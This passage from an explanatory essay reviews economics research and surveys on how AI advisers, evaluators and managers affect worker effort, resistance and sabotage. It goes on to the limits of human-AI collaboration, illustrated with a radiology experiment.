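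"Bias" here means departing from the employer's aims, while antagonism depends on what the worker wants. In Stanford HAI's example, the unbiased machine is the one that antagonizes the manager.

### Two kinds of distrust

The recruiter in this model knows exactly how capable and how biased the machine is, and resentment does not affect her decision. She distrusts it only in the sense that she expects its choice to go against her interests. She accepts its recommendation when she has found nobody, because an unwelcome colleague is better for her than none. If she rejected every recommendation out of dislike, the company would get 0.72, the same as without a machine.

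Doubting the machine's competence also makes her work harder, whoever has the authority to decide, whereas expecting bias does so only when she decides. In the last section, underestimating the machine's capability as 0.2 instead of 0.5 raised her effort as the decision-maker from 0.48 to 0.67. If the machine had authority, the same mistake would raise her effort from 0.40 to 0.64, because she would expect it to find nobody more often and leave the choice to her.

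Doubt about the machine's competence is also easier to correct than dislike of its choices. An employee who wrongly doubts the machine will change her mind if she sees enough of its results, but evidence that it reliably picks people she dislikes will only confirm her reason to work. An employer who relied on her low opinion of a good machine to motivate her would have to keep her from learning how good it is.

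The experiments on effort mostly concern the AI's competence. Dell'Acqua varied how accurate the recruiters' AI was, but not whose interests it served. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people put in less effort when the AI's predictions were confident, but they had no reason to prefer a false verdict to a true one.

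No experiment appears to have tested the antagonistic result directly. Evidence on decision authority is scarce in general; *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026), which proposes a framework for designing workplaces, found only nine pieces of direct evidence in the literature it covered. In one relevant experiment, by Ma, Masschelein and Chong, 161 people did online tasks modelled on work with AI. Participants who could overrule the AI early on became more motivated and better equipped to understand complex tasks, according to the University of Auckland's *Early autonomy over AI boosts employee motivation* (2024). HR Dive reports that those who also received incentive pay were more likely to work harder at getting the final decision right. This fits the prediction that people work harder when they hold authority, but the researchers tested the right to overrule, not bias.

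A direct test would vary both what the machine chooses and who has the final say. Some participants would work with a machine that chooses what they want, and others with an equally capable machine that chooses what they don't want. Half of each group would have the final say. Using the numbers above, the unwelcome machine should raise effort from 0.48 to 0.76 among those with the final say and leave it at 0.40 among those without it. If effort rose equally with and without the final say, anger or doubt about the machine's competence would explain the result better than the model does.

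### Leaving, losing heart and complaining

Athey and colleagues assume that the recruiter never resigns. In the example, she gets 0.329 with the antagonistic adviser, slightly more than she would without a machine but much less than the 0.435 with the unbiased one. Suppose a rival offers the same job with an unbiased adviser, and that her payoffs and the company's are in the same units. The company would have to pay her 0.106 more to keep her but gains only 0.100 from antagonizing her, so it would do better to give her the unbiased adviser.

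*Designing AI-Mediated Communication in Teams* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model where a firm uses AI to influence what colleagues tell one another. The workers in the model reason perfectly and don't distrust the system, but the firm still needs them to accept it, which restricts what the firm can have it disclose.

A bonus would be a more direct way to get the recruiter to work harder. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) models people who accept an AI's answer to save effort, and in that model the problem shrinks as the reward for a correct answer grows. In the recruiter example, though, a bonus would cost the company more than it brings in. Offering her 0.01 for every hire she finds while the unbiased machine advises her would raise her effort by 0.01, which is worth 0.004 to the company, but it would cost about 0.005 because the company would also pay for the people she was going to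 find anyway. Antagonism costs the company less only because it leaves the recruiter worse off, and she will accept that only if she has no better option.

She may also become discouraged. The model assumes that an hour of reading is equally tiring whether she likes the machine or resents it. If resentment made all effort 27% more tiring for her, her effort would fall to about 0.60, and the company would do no better than without a machine. At 41%, it would do no better than with the unbiased adviser. Nobody has measured this for antagonistic AI, but increases of that size are plausible for someone who believes her employer bought software to annoy her. Abel studied workers evaluated by AI and found negative effects that persisted even when the AI explicitly applied human criteria.

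The scheme also depends on the recruiter knowing about the bias before she chooses how hard to work. HKUST Business Review describes research in which simply telling people about possible AI bias reduced their blind trust in its fairness, and warns that employees who are unaware of an AI's limitations may accept unfavourable outcomes more readily. A recruiter who was unaware of the bias would have no reason to work harder. The employer therefore has to disclose it, which gives both the recruiter and the rejected applicants grounds for complaint. HKUST Business Review advises employers to track resignations, complaints and appeals as well as a tool's accuracy. An employer experimenting with antagonistic AI would have particular reason to do this, because counting only hours of reading would miss the people who had left.

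### Investigating or obstructing

The recruiter in the model can keep an unwelcome machine from deciding only by finding a better applicant. She can keep quiet about what she finds but can't invent anything, because Athey and colleagues assume that others can verify her reports. She also can't interfere with the machine, whereas real employees can enter wrong data, delay the software's introduction or make sure its trial goes badly.

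Extending the example shows when she would want to. Suppose the machine now finds the company's favourite 90% of the time, without bias, but this applicant is worth only 0.1*b* to the recruiter (β = 0.1). The other numbers stay the same.

| | Company's payoff | Recruiter's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides | 0.907 | 0.075 |
| Machine advises, recruiter decides | 0.900 | 0.337 |
| Somebody has disabled the machine | 0.720 | 0.320 |

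If the machine decides, the recruiter gains 0.245 by disabling it, and she will do so unless the trouble and the risk of getting caught outweigh that gain. The company loses 0.187 if she does. If the recruiter decides, she has no reason to disable the machine, because she can overrule it when she has found someone and use it when she hasn't. The company loses only 0.007 by leaving the decision to her.

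This extension goes beyond what Athey and colleagues claim and covers only a single decision. If the recruiter expects the company to replace her once the machine has built a good record, she has a reason to spoil that record even while she holds full authority. An employer can't remove her fear of being replaced by giving her the final say for now.

Employees who work harder to pre-empt a machine's decision and employees who sabotage the machine both want to keep it from making an unwelcome choice. The extra effort gives the employer something to use, such as a former employer's opinion of an applicant, while sabotage deprives the employer of something, such as accurate data or a working machine. An employer who counts only how often the machine's recommendations take effect will see the same low number in both cases.

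People can also make a machine less useful without wanting to harm anything. In Almog's experiment, some participants kept their own poor answers to protect their image, not to investigate or sabotage.

### Surveys about sabotage

The most widely quoted figure on sabotage comes from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. Writer (2026) announced in April that 29% of employees, and 44% of those in Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. In December 2025 and January 2026, Writer and the research firm Workplace Intelligence surveyed 1,200 senior executives and 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe, at organizations with at least 100 staff. The 29% refers only to the employees, or about 350 people.

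Writer defined sabotage very broadly. Its examples are entering company information into public tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. An employee who secretly pays for a better chatbot than the one her employer provides would count as a saboteur, even though she may be very keen on AI. Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, adds clearer examples of sabotage, such as tampering with performance reviews or deliberately producing little to make AI look ineffective. Writer's announcement doesn't give a separate figure for these acts, so they could account for most of the 29% or hardly any of it.

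The reasons people gave were also mixed. According to Angelo, 30% of those who admitted sabotage, or about 9% of all employees surveyed, feared that AI would take their job. Security concerned 28%, while 26% thought AI diminished their value or creativity and 26% blamed a badly executed company strategy. Concern about security could explain why someone refused to use a tool, but hardly why someone pasted company data into a public chatbot, which again suggests that the survey grouped very different people together.

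The sample in Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) leaves out some likely resisters. Employees had to be using generative AI at work already, which excluded anyone who had avoided it altogether. The report also describes them as non-technical staff, so the sample seems to exclude the engineers with the best opportunities to interfere with AI.

An earlier Writer survey produced a similar number. Virtualization Review's *Enterprise AI Survey Shows Divisions, Tension & Sabotage* (2025) puts that survey's sample at 800 executives and 800 employees. IAPP's *Survey explores how employees really feel about workplace AI* reports that a third of employees admitted to refusing to use AI tools, tampering with the tools' performance or using unapproved ones. The similar results give the figure some support, but both surveys define the behaviour too broadly to show how many people did anything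 destructive.

TELUS Health, which sells health and wellbeing services to employers, has made a similar claim with even less detail. At a company event in Sydney in September 2026, its Asia-Pacific head, Jamie MacLennan, said its research was finding "a significant number of staff" who were sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Human Resources Director's *Staff sabotaging AI rollouts over job security fears* (2026) reports the remark but doesn't give a percentage, the question asked or any details of the sample. MacLennan also quoted a mental health score of 63.1, which matches the score in a TELUS Health survey of 3,000 people in Canada, reported by Benefits Canada, but nothing connects the sabotage claim to that survey. He blamed employers who tell staff, especially younger ones, that AI will take their jobs. This is plausible, but it is his interpretation.

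Both companies stand to gain from the problem they describe. Writer's announcement recommends enterprise AI platforms with central supervision, which Writer sells, and TELUS Health's speakers in Sydney argued that employers should invest in reducing psychological risks at work. Their numbers may still be accurate, but the companies have a reason to choose a broad definition and an alarming word. Later coverage can also make the result sound more certain. For example, Smith (2026) writes in *Are your workers actively sabotaging your AI rollout?* that three in ten employees "are actively sabotaging" their company's AI strategy.

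Self-reports could also understate sabotage. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI, so saboteurs had good reason not to admit what they did. Aram Arslanian, a consultant whom Smith interviewed, says that people who appear to comply while undermining a project are among the most damaging resisters and the easiest to miss. The 29% therefore isn't a reliable upper or lower limit on sabotage. A better study would compare what employees do with what they report, for example by checking software logs for deliberately wrong entries, and would estimate how much sabotage cost the employer.

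### How workers resist in practice

Research by people with no product to sell explains more fully why people resist. *Moving beyond conventional resistance and resistors* (Cieslak and Valor Martínez, 2025) reviews 63 papers on employees' resistance to digital technology in general. The papers mostly attributed this resistance to workers' sense that their jobs were vulnerable. Cieslak and Valor Martínez consider this too narrow, because a job provides more than pay. In their model, people notice a threat to something they value at work, react emotionally and then act.

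*When workplace technology feels like a threat, not a shortcut* (Nordqvist, 2026) explains four ways in which a tool can come to feel threatening. It may burden people, for instance by making them enter the same information into an old system and a new one. It may diminish them by making a hard-won skill worth less, disempower them by taking over decisions, or isolate them from colleagues. Only disempowerment has a direct counterpart in the model by Athey and colleagues, although extra work could enter it as a higher cost of effort. A recruiter who resists the software because she misses talking to her colleagues won't change her mind if it starts recommending candidates she likes.

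The review organizes earlier findings and doesn't measure how common each reaction is, but it explains why employers shouldn't rely on a single word such as "sabotage" when deciding what to do. Someone who has to enter everything twice needs a better system, while someone whose expertise is losing value may need a different role.

*Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020) reviews fieldwork on workers whose employers or online platforms use algorithms to direct, evaluate and discipline them. Much of the workers' resistance, which the paper calls "algoactivism", is quiet. Fashion buyers adapted an algorithm's recommendations to fit their professional experience, and staff at a sales company refused to learn the rules of games their employer had introduced to motivate them. Uber drivers switched off their driver mode in certain neighbourhoods and stayed in residential areas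 to avoid passengers coming from bars.

Angèle Christin's study of web journalists and legal professionals shows how much these tactics can differ in their effects. Some dragged their feet, ignoring the risk scores or audience figures they were supposed to use. The employer then loses whatever the algorithm could have contributed, but the algorithm stays intact. Others gamed the system by changing the information they entered until it produced the score they wanted, which is more harmful because colleagues may rely on that score. Still others openly criticized the data and methods behind the algorithms as crude and problematic. This is much closer to the recruiter's extra reading, since an employer can check the criticism and fix the system.

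Criticising a machine can take a lot of investigation. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica analysed more than 10,000 files on criminal defendants in Florida and published their data with a critique of COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The company that owned COMPAS and several academics then disputed how to measure fairness, and some communities later held public discussions about how their own tools worked. The journalists weren't employees trying to keep a decision for themselves, but their distrust led them to produce information that other people could use.

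Sabotage is much older than AI. Kellogg and colleagues cite studies of factory workers who damaged machines, stole supplies and collectively held back effort when technology set the pace of their work. Modern sabotage often takes the form of data obfuscation, in which people block data collection or produce so much data that it becomes hard to interpret. Researchers have observed police officers and legal professionals doing both.

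These studies provide better evidence than the surveys do that such behaviour occurs, because researchers looked at particular acts in particular workplaces. But they are no better at showing how common it is, and they seldom establish whether it destroyed value. A lawyer who ignores a crude risk score may protect a defendant, and a driver who avoids drunk passengers may be sensibly protecting herself. Many of the workers objected more to surveillance or low pay than to any particular machine decision.

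Workers also differ in their opportunities to resist. *How Platform Workers Contest Algorithmic Management*, a study of Uber drivers, finds that what drivers do depends on their motives and resources. It disputes the assumption that all workers have the same tactics available and use them mainly in reaction to the platform. Logging off when the offers are bad, for example, is possible for a driver with savings but probably not for one whose rent is due that night.

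Workers can sometimes get a say in how an employer uses a machine, which gives them less reason to obstruct it. UPS drivers negotiated an agreement through their union that the company can't track them without telling them or discipline them based on data alone. Nordqvist describes an OECD experiment at three German manufacturers in which workers, managers and works council representatives discussed the design of such systems together. They were able to arrive at designs they believed would improve jobs while keeping the productivity gains. The experiment recorded participants' opinions of the designs, but not whether anyone later worked harder or sabotaged less.

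## Effort when a machine evaluates, directs or works beside people

In the cases so far, the recruiter has either made the final choice or contributed to it. Software can also score her work, choose which applications she reads, or do the same job alongside her. In these cases, there is no decision she could keep from the machine by working harder. Her effort depends on what she thinks it will achieve, and experiments have found both increases and decreases.

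### When a machine grades the work

In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 2,280 Americans to spend a few minutes helping a good cause, without naming it. The 1,491 who agreed then wrote a message encouraging people to donate to a local food bank. The researchers told some participants that a group of people would rate their message and others that an AI would. Some participants in both conditions also earned one cent per point on the 100-point rating, plus $10 if their message was among the 20 best. The researchers timed the writing without telling the participants.

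The researchers had also asked how much priority the government should give to food shortages, and used the answers to divide participants into a more committed half and a less committed half. The table shows how AI evaluation changed writing time compared with human evaluation. Unpaid volunteers with human evaluators wrote for 294 seconds on average.

| | No performance pay | Performance pay |
|---|---|---|
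| Less committed | 36 seconds less | 40 seconds less |
| More committed | 22 seconds more | 10 seconds less |

The less committed volunteers reduced their effort by 11–14%. The changes among the more committed were small enough to be due to chance. The study measured commitment indirectly, with a question about government priorities, but people in the upper half on this measure also gave 27% more of their bonus to the food bank.

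Performance pay increased writing time by 42 seconds under human evaluation and by 26 seconds under AI evaluation, so it didn't make up for the effect of AI evaluation. One reason may be that the bonus depended on the AI's rating. Participants thought the AI was worse than people at identifying effective messages, and someone who expects almost random ratings would expect to gain little from writing a better message.

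This can't be the whole explanation, because less committed people cut their writing time by about as much when no money was at stake. In that group, accounting for how effective people thought the evaluator was reduced the estimated effect only from 41 seconds to 31. Abel and colleagues conclude that AI evaluation also has a motivational cost. That is plausible, but the 31 seconds are only the part of the effect that their questions didn't explain.

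Less writing time did not always mean noticeably worse messages. When less committed volunteers expected an AI evaluator, human raters scored their unpaid messages 3.5 points lower out of 100, but found no clear difference in the paid messages. Writing time is therefore a better measure of the volunteers' willingness to work than of the quality of the messages the food bank received.

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) found that an AI evaluator can make people produce more. They paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Those who expected ChatGPT to grade them wrote longer captions than those who expected a graduate student (251 characters versus 229) but spent less time on each (85 seconds versus 94). For a given length, their captions were also 12–21% of a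 standard deviation worse, whether people or an AI graded them.

Workers with an AI evaluator wrote more characters but spent less time, so whether they seemed to work harder depends on the measure. They were also almost twice as likely to use outside tools, judging by how often they pasted in text. Their captions were slightly worse, but outside tools don't explain this, because captions written with outside help tended to be better. An employer might still accept the lower quality because the AI graded all the captions for $11.67, while the human graders cost $6,480.

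Automation can also change effort when no AI judges the work. Strobel (2025), in *The impact of process automation on performance*, treated an automated bonus as one whose criteria someone has to set in advance. She gave 254 online workers 120 points each and let them choose how many to give up as "effort". Each point a worker gave up earned a manager two points. Workers also received a 120-point bonus if their effort reached a threshold. The manager set the threshold after seeing the worker's effort or, in the automated version, before. The bonus cost the manager nothing.

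Each worker stated her effort for both versions. Average effort was 62 points when the manager would set the threshold afterwards and 51 when he had to set it in advance. Workers thought the two versions were about equally fair and gave them about the same chance of getting the bonus. But they expected the automated threshold to be 11 points lower, almost exactly the drop in effort.

Workers wrongly expected the thresholds to differ between the two versions. Managers set similar thresholds in both, averaging 68, which was higher than workers expected in either. An employer could prevent this mistake by announcing the threshold, but only if it sets the threshold in advance.

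The evidence is mixed on whether people take a machine's judgment less personally. Strobel describes an experiment by Corgnet in which workers reacted less negatively when an algorithm dismissed them than when a person did. Abel and colleagues cite a study by Margalit and Raviv in which praise from an AI manager motivated people less than praise from a human manager. Both results suggest that people care less about a machine's judgment than a person's.

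A follow-up by Abel and colleagues suggests, by contrast, that criticism from an AI leads to less effort than criticism from people. A week after the first task, volunteers learned whether their message had scored above or below the median and could write a campaign slogan without pay. Among unpaid volunteers with below-median scores, those rated by the AI spent about 13 seconds, or 20%, less on the slogan than those rated by people. This result is borderline, and the researchers found no such gap among people who had scored above the median.

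### When a machine assigns or monitors the work

Workers may welcome a machine that assigns tasks if they suspect people of favouritism. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) describes a 15-day experiment in a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. Fifty workers collected products from the shelves, usually about 20 per list. Half got each list from an algorithm by scanning a bar code, and the other half got it from a person who, according to Olin Blog, secretly followed the same algorithm.

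The workers who scanned a code rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation and picked products 15.6–17.9% more efficiently. The lower figure accounts for differences in workload, time of day and workers. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022) gives an earlier figure of almost 20%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* adds that the warehouse paid by the hour, so faster workers didn't earn more, and that the gains were largest among workers who cared most about fairness. The sample was small, but a second experiment with other warehouse workers produced similar results.

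It isn't clear that the algorithm made anyone work harder than before. Workers had previously taken a printed list from a pile on a table, and neither group in the experiment kept doing this. The person handing out lists may instead have made workers slower, for example if they suspected him of saving the easy lists for his friends.

In the warehouse, only the apparent source of the lists differed. An algorithm that changes who does what can make performance worse. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) tested one at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where 95 legal analysts handled 1,405 cases in the second half of 2023. Managers assigned cases to 39 of the analysts, who completed about 40% of them on time. An algorithm assigned cases to the other 56, which lowered their on-time rate by about 5 percentage points.

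This estimate is somewhat uncertain (*p* = 0.07), and the result is weaker without adjustments for differences between analysts and cases. Fines and appeals were similar in both groups, so carelessness apparently doesn't explain why the managers' analysts finished more cases.

Ferreira and Cermeño León attribute the drop to the loss of managers' knowledge about their analysts. The algorithm used each case's complexity and deadlines, but it had no data on which analysts wrote well or stayed reliable under pressure. Managers knew some of this and gave complex cases to experienced analysts. The analysts with algorithmic lists may therefore have worked just as hard and still finished less. The experiment also left managers with fewer analysts to assign work to, which may have helped them choose more carefully than they could have for the whole agency.

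The researchers also displayed a suggested completion date on some randomly chosen cases. These dates raised on-time completion by about 4 percentage points, mostly for cases that managers had assigned. The agency could therefore have gained from the software's scheduling without giving up its managers' judgment.

A human manager can also respond to how a worker is doing that day. Li, Li and Zhang (2026), in *AI v.s. Humans as Managers*, present an economic model in which effort is harder for a worker at some times than at others, and only she knows when. A human manager can adapt supervision to her circumstances, while an AI manager can use only public information. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines how workers experience AI in different roles, reports that when AI took over coordination, workers had fewer opportunities to ask a manager questions, negotiate exceptions or learn from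 colleagues.

In *Performance consequences of automated workplace control*, Dorner and Fellner-Röhling (2025) studied a simple form of control, a minimum output below which people earn nothing. Over five 90-second rounds, 244 people, nearly all students, earned money for each on-screen slider they moved exactly to its midpoint. Each had an "employer", another participant who earned money from the same sliders. For some workers, the employer decided in each round whether to impose the minimum. For others, an algorithm decided on the employer's behalf, in effect by tossing a coin.

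Workers placed an average of about 28 sliders correctly. When the human employer imposed a minimum, they placed 2.4 more than when the employer didn't, whereas a minimum imposed by the algorithm made no detectable difference. Workers who faced a minimum did equally well under both. The difference came from rounds without a minimum, in which people placed about two fewer sliders under the employer than under the algorithm. They may have taken the employer's leniency as permission to relax.

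Even this is uncertain, because the difference in rounds without a minimum was borderline. Employers also chose when to impose the minimum, so rounds with and without it may have differed in other ways. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling's preplanned analysis, which covered only the first round, found no effect of control.

The study then measured workers' trust in the employer. Each worker received 100 points and could send some of them to the employer, who got three times that amount and could return any amount. Workers who had faced a minimum were less likely to send anything, and it made no detectable difference whether the employer or the algorithm had imposed it. Only 23 of the 240 workers in this analysis sent nothing, so the result depends on few people. If the result holds up, control creates distrust of the employer even when an algorithm imposes it.

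People may accept lower pay from an AI manager without losing motivation. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (2025) reports an experiment in which 382 people worked under human, AI or mixed management in a virtual workplace built in the video game Minecraft. The AI manager gave lower ratings and cut wages by 40%, but workers were no less motivated and felt no less fairly treated. This doesn't justify cutting pay in a real company, where staff could leave for a better-paid job.

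### When a machine works next to people

A machine that only works beside people can still affect their effort by changing what they expect to earn. *In competition, people get discouraged by competent robots* (Lefkowitz, 2019) gives the example of a cashier working beside an automatic checkout machine. It also describes an experiment by Kshirsagar and colleagues in which people competed with a robotic arm. Both counted how often the letter G appeared in strings of characters and put a block in the matching bin.

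Sixty people each played ten two-minute rounds for prizes of up to $3.90. Their chance of winning was

(own score − robot's score + 50) / 100.

Four years later, Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, reported a second experiment with 60 people in which the robot's work helped them. The chance of winning was now

(own score + robot's score) / 100.

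In both experiments, one more correct answer raised a person's chance of winning by one percentage point, however well the robot did. With a $2 prize, this is worth 2 cents on average. Someone who cares only about average earnings and effort should therefore ignore the robot's performance.

Dreyfuss and colleagues expected people to respond to the robot because losing is more disappointing for someone who expected to win. A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let *p* be the chance of winning and *v* the prize. The average prize is *pv*, and the person also suffers an average disappointment of *kp*(1 − *p*)*v*, where *k* is how much she minds being disappointed. Another percentage point is then worth

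(*v*/100) × (1 − *k* + 2*kp*),

which increases with *p*. When she will probably lose, a slightly better chance mainly raises her hopes. When she will probably win, it mainly makes disappointment less likely. The table shows the value of one more correct answer to someone who has scored 25, with a $2 prize and *k* = 0.5.

| Robot's score | Chance of winning if the robot competes | Value of one more answer | Chance of winning if the robot helps | Value of one more answer |
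|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 60% | 2.2 cents | 40% | 1.8 cents |
| 25 | 50% | 2.0 cents | 50% | 2.0 cents |
| 35 | 40% | 1.8 cents | 60% | 2.2 cents |

A better robot should therefore discourage people when it competes with them and encourage them when it helps them. When it competed, each extra point it scored lowered the person's score by 0.043 points. When it helped, each extra point raised the person's score by an estimated 0.023 points. This second estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect, but the difference between the two effects was clear.

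These effects are small. When a competing robot scores ten points more, the person's score falls by less than half a point. But people barely responded to money either, and raising the prize by a dollar improved their scores by only about a third of a point. Dreyfuss and colleagues suggest that robots might have larger effects in jobs where people respond more strongly to pay. They ran the two experiments separately, so they did not randomly assign people to payment rules.

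The payment rule also affected what people thought of the robot and themselves. They liked a better robot less when it competed with them and more when it helped them. A better robot made them feel less competent under both rules, but the effect was much larger when it competed.

An employer can sometimes choose how a machine's performance affects workers' pay. Dreyfuss and colleagues give the example of an online marketplace that offers designs from both AI systems and freelancers. If customers pay for each design, a better AI may take work away from the freelancers. If customers pay a subscription and the freelancers receive a fixed share of the revenue, the same AI can raise their income by attracting more customers.

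### Why effort rises in some cases and falls in others

Many of these results depend on whether people think more effort will change their reward. Suppose the recruiter gets a $100 bonus if her evaluator rates her month's work as good. If her manager evaluates her, she expects an extra day of careful reading to raise her chance of a good rating from 50% to 60%, so the day is worth $10. If she thinks software would barely detect the difference, raising her chance only to 52%, the day is worth $2. Doubling the bonus raises these amounts to $20 and $4, so she still has much less reason to work carefully for the software. If she thinks the software's standard is so low that she will meet it anyway, as many of Strobel's workers may have thought, the extra day is worth nothing.

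This reasoning doesn't explain the warehouse result, because workers there earned the same hourly wage however fast they picked. Perceived fairness explains that result better, but it doesn't explain Strobel's, because her workers considered both versions about equally fair. Earlier studies cited in the Minecraft paper found higher productivity under AI management when workers valued its consistency, particularly if they expected a human manager to be biased. An employer whose staff already trust their manager to be fair may therefore gain little by replacing that manager with an algorithm.

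People who prefer a machine to make a decision may still dislike the result. In an experiment by Chugunova and Luhan, more than 60% of participants chose an algorithm over a person to divide earnings between them and someone else. They considered its decisions as fair as a person's but were less satisfied with them. Divisions that followed no recognizable principle of fairness annoyed participants most, and the simple algorithm was more likely than a person to produce them. A company that adopts an algorithm for its impartiality may lose that advantage if staff can't see any principle in its decisions.

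Some of the food bank's volunteers may have kept up their effort because they were committed to its purpose. Someone who wants hungry people to get food has a reason to write a good message whether a person or a machine grades it, a reason that people counting the letter G don't have. But only the volunteer experiment tested this, and its participants wrote for about five minutes.

Dorner and Fellner-Röhling cite a study by Herz and Zihlmann that appears to contradict that finding, in which the most intrinsically motivated workers reacted worst to monitoring. The two findings are compatible if enjoying the work and caring about its result are different motives. Once software scores every minute of her work, a recruiter may stop enjoying reading applications, but she still has a reason to read them carefully if she wants her hospital to have good nurses.

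## When people and machines together decide better or worse than either alone

Even a recruiter who reads carefully needs some sign of when to overrule the machine. Researchers call it complementarity when a person and a machine together decide better than either would alone. Many studies of AI assistance use the easier test of whether people do better with the machine than without it. A poor judge can pass that test by copying a good machine, but then her employer could have used the machine without her.

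Dividing up the cases before anyone decides is one way to get some of the benefit. Suppose a doctor and a machine each diagnose the same 100 patients.

| Kind of case | Patients | Machine right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear X-ray | 60 | 57 | 51 |
| Blurred X-ray, informative medical history | 30 | 18 | 26 |
| Blurred X-ray, no useful history | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 81 | 82 |

If the doctor takes the 30 patients in the second row and the machine takes the rest, together they get 89 right. Dividing the patients this way requires knowing only which kind of patient each one is, not whether the doctor or the machine is right about that patient.

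Now suppose the machine learns to read medical histories and gets 27 of those 30 patients right. Its total rises to 90, and the best way to divide the work is to give it every case.

### How often combinations beat their better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came in decision tasks. Combinations did better when the task was to create something, such as a text, though far fewer experiments covered such tasks.

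Whether people and AI did better together than either did alone depended heavily on which was better at the task. In one experiment on identifying birds, people were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is right about it. If so, as AI improves and outperforms people at more tasks, the combination will more often do worse than the AI alone. The AI systems in these experiments are now old, so the average result is weak evidence about current systems.

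### Radiologists and an AI that reads X-rays

The losses also occur among professionals. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, and random assignment determined whether they also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. For each medical condition, they estimated the probability that the patient had it and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

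The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but it read only the image. The patient's history contained laboratory results, vital signs and notes from the doctor who had ordered the X-ray, which can resolve ambiguities in the image. For example, a cloudy patch on a lung may be pus, blood or some other fluid, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. They could therefore improve on the AI's judgments, and an ideal combination of the two would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists.

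Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions closed 18% of the average gap between its probabilities and their own, but they became no more accurate on average. Laziness is an unlikely explanation, because they took about 4% longer with the AI than without it. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no clear difference.

The gains and losses from the predictions cancelled out on average. The predictions helped when the AI gave a condition a probability near zero, and hurt when it gave an intermediate probability. They could not have hurt someone who combined the evidence correctly, because she would have given an uninformative prediction no weight.

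To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model in which

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(odds from her own reading).

The odds are the probability that the patient has the condition divided by the probability that he doesn't. The evidence from the AI is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply those odds. Under Bayes' rule, the weights *b* and *d* are both 1. In the November 2025 revision of the paper's earlier version, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) estimated *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.87.

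Suppose a radiologist's own reading gives a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI's prediction should multiply the odds by eight. Her odds should rise to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights (and ignoring a constant in the model), her probability rises to only 34%. The August 2026 version uses a different estimation technique and also concludes that radiologists give the AI too little weight.

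Giving too little weight to the machine's advice would not alone have made the radiologists' decisions worse. A radiologist who weighs her own evidence correctly but moves only part of the way towards the right probability will change too few decisions. A perfect reasoner would also have made each of the changes she does make.

The radiologists' second mistake, which caused the damage, was to treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment, although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has noticed a suspicious shadow puts the probability at 60%. The AI's prediction is 30%. Because that is three times the usual rate, she takes it as further evidence of the condition and raises her estimate. But for an X-ray with that shadow, the AI would usually have predicted a higher figure if the patient had the condition, so the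 30% should lower her estimate.

Agarwal and colleagues grouped the radiologists' assessments by the effect this second mistake would have. The error in the table is the absolute difference between the stated probability and the specialists' verdict, coded as 0 or 1.

| Effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
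| Right direction, possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| Wrong direction | 21.5% | +0.043 |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to almost exactly zero.

These mistakes also affect how a hospital should divide patients between radiologists and AI. For each AI prediction, Agarwal and colleagues calculated whether the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI would do best. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient. For airspace opacity, a kind of cloudy patch, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take about half of the cases, most without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the prediction much more often.

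The AI in this experiment, CheXpert, dates from 2019 and was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays, without medical histories. Radiologists would have less to add to a system that also used the history, so the half-and-half split isn't a reliable guide to current practice. The radiologists' mistakes may well persist with newer AI, because its assessment would still be based on the same X-ray as the radiologist's.

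A hospital also can't easily avoid the problem by giving the AI only to the radiologists who benefit from it. Yu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data and found that neither a radiologist's characteristics nor her accuracy without the AI predicted whether it would help her.

### A way to find the best division of cases

A hospital or a fact-checking service could divide its cases in too many ways to test them all. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, whose finding about effort came up earlier, Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky develop a method that needs only one curve.

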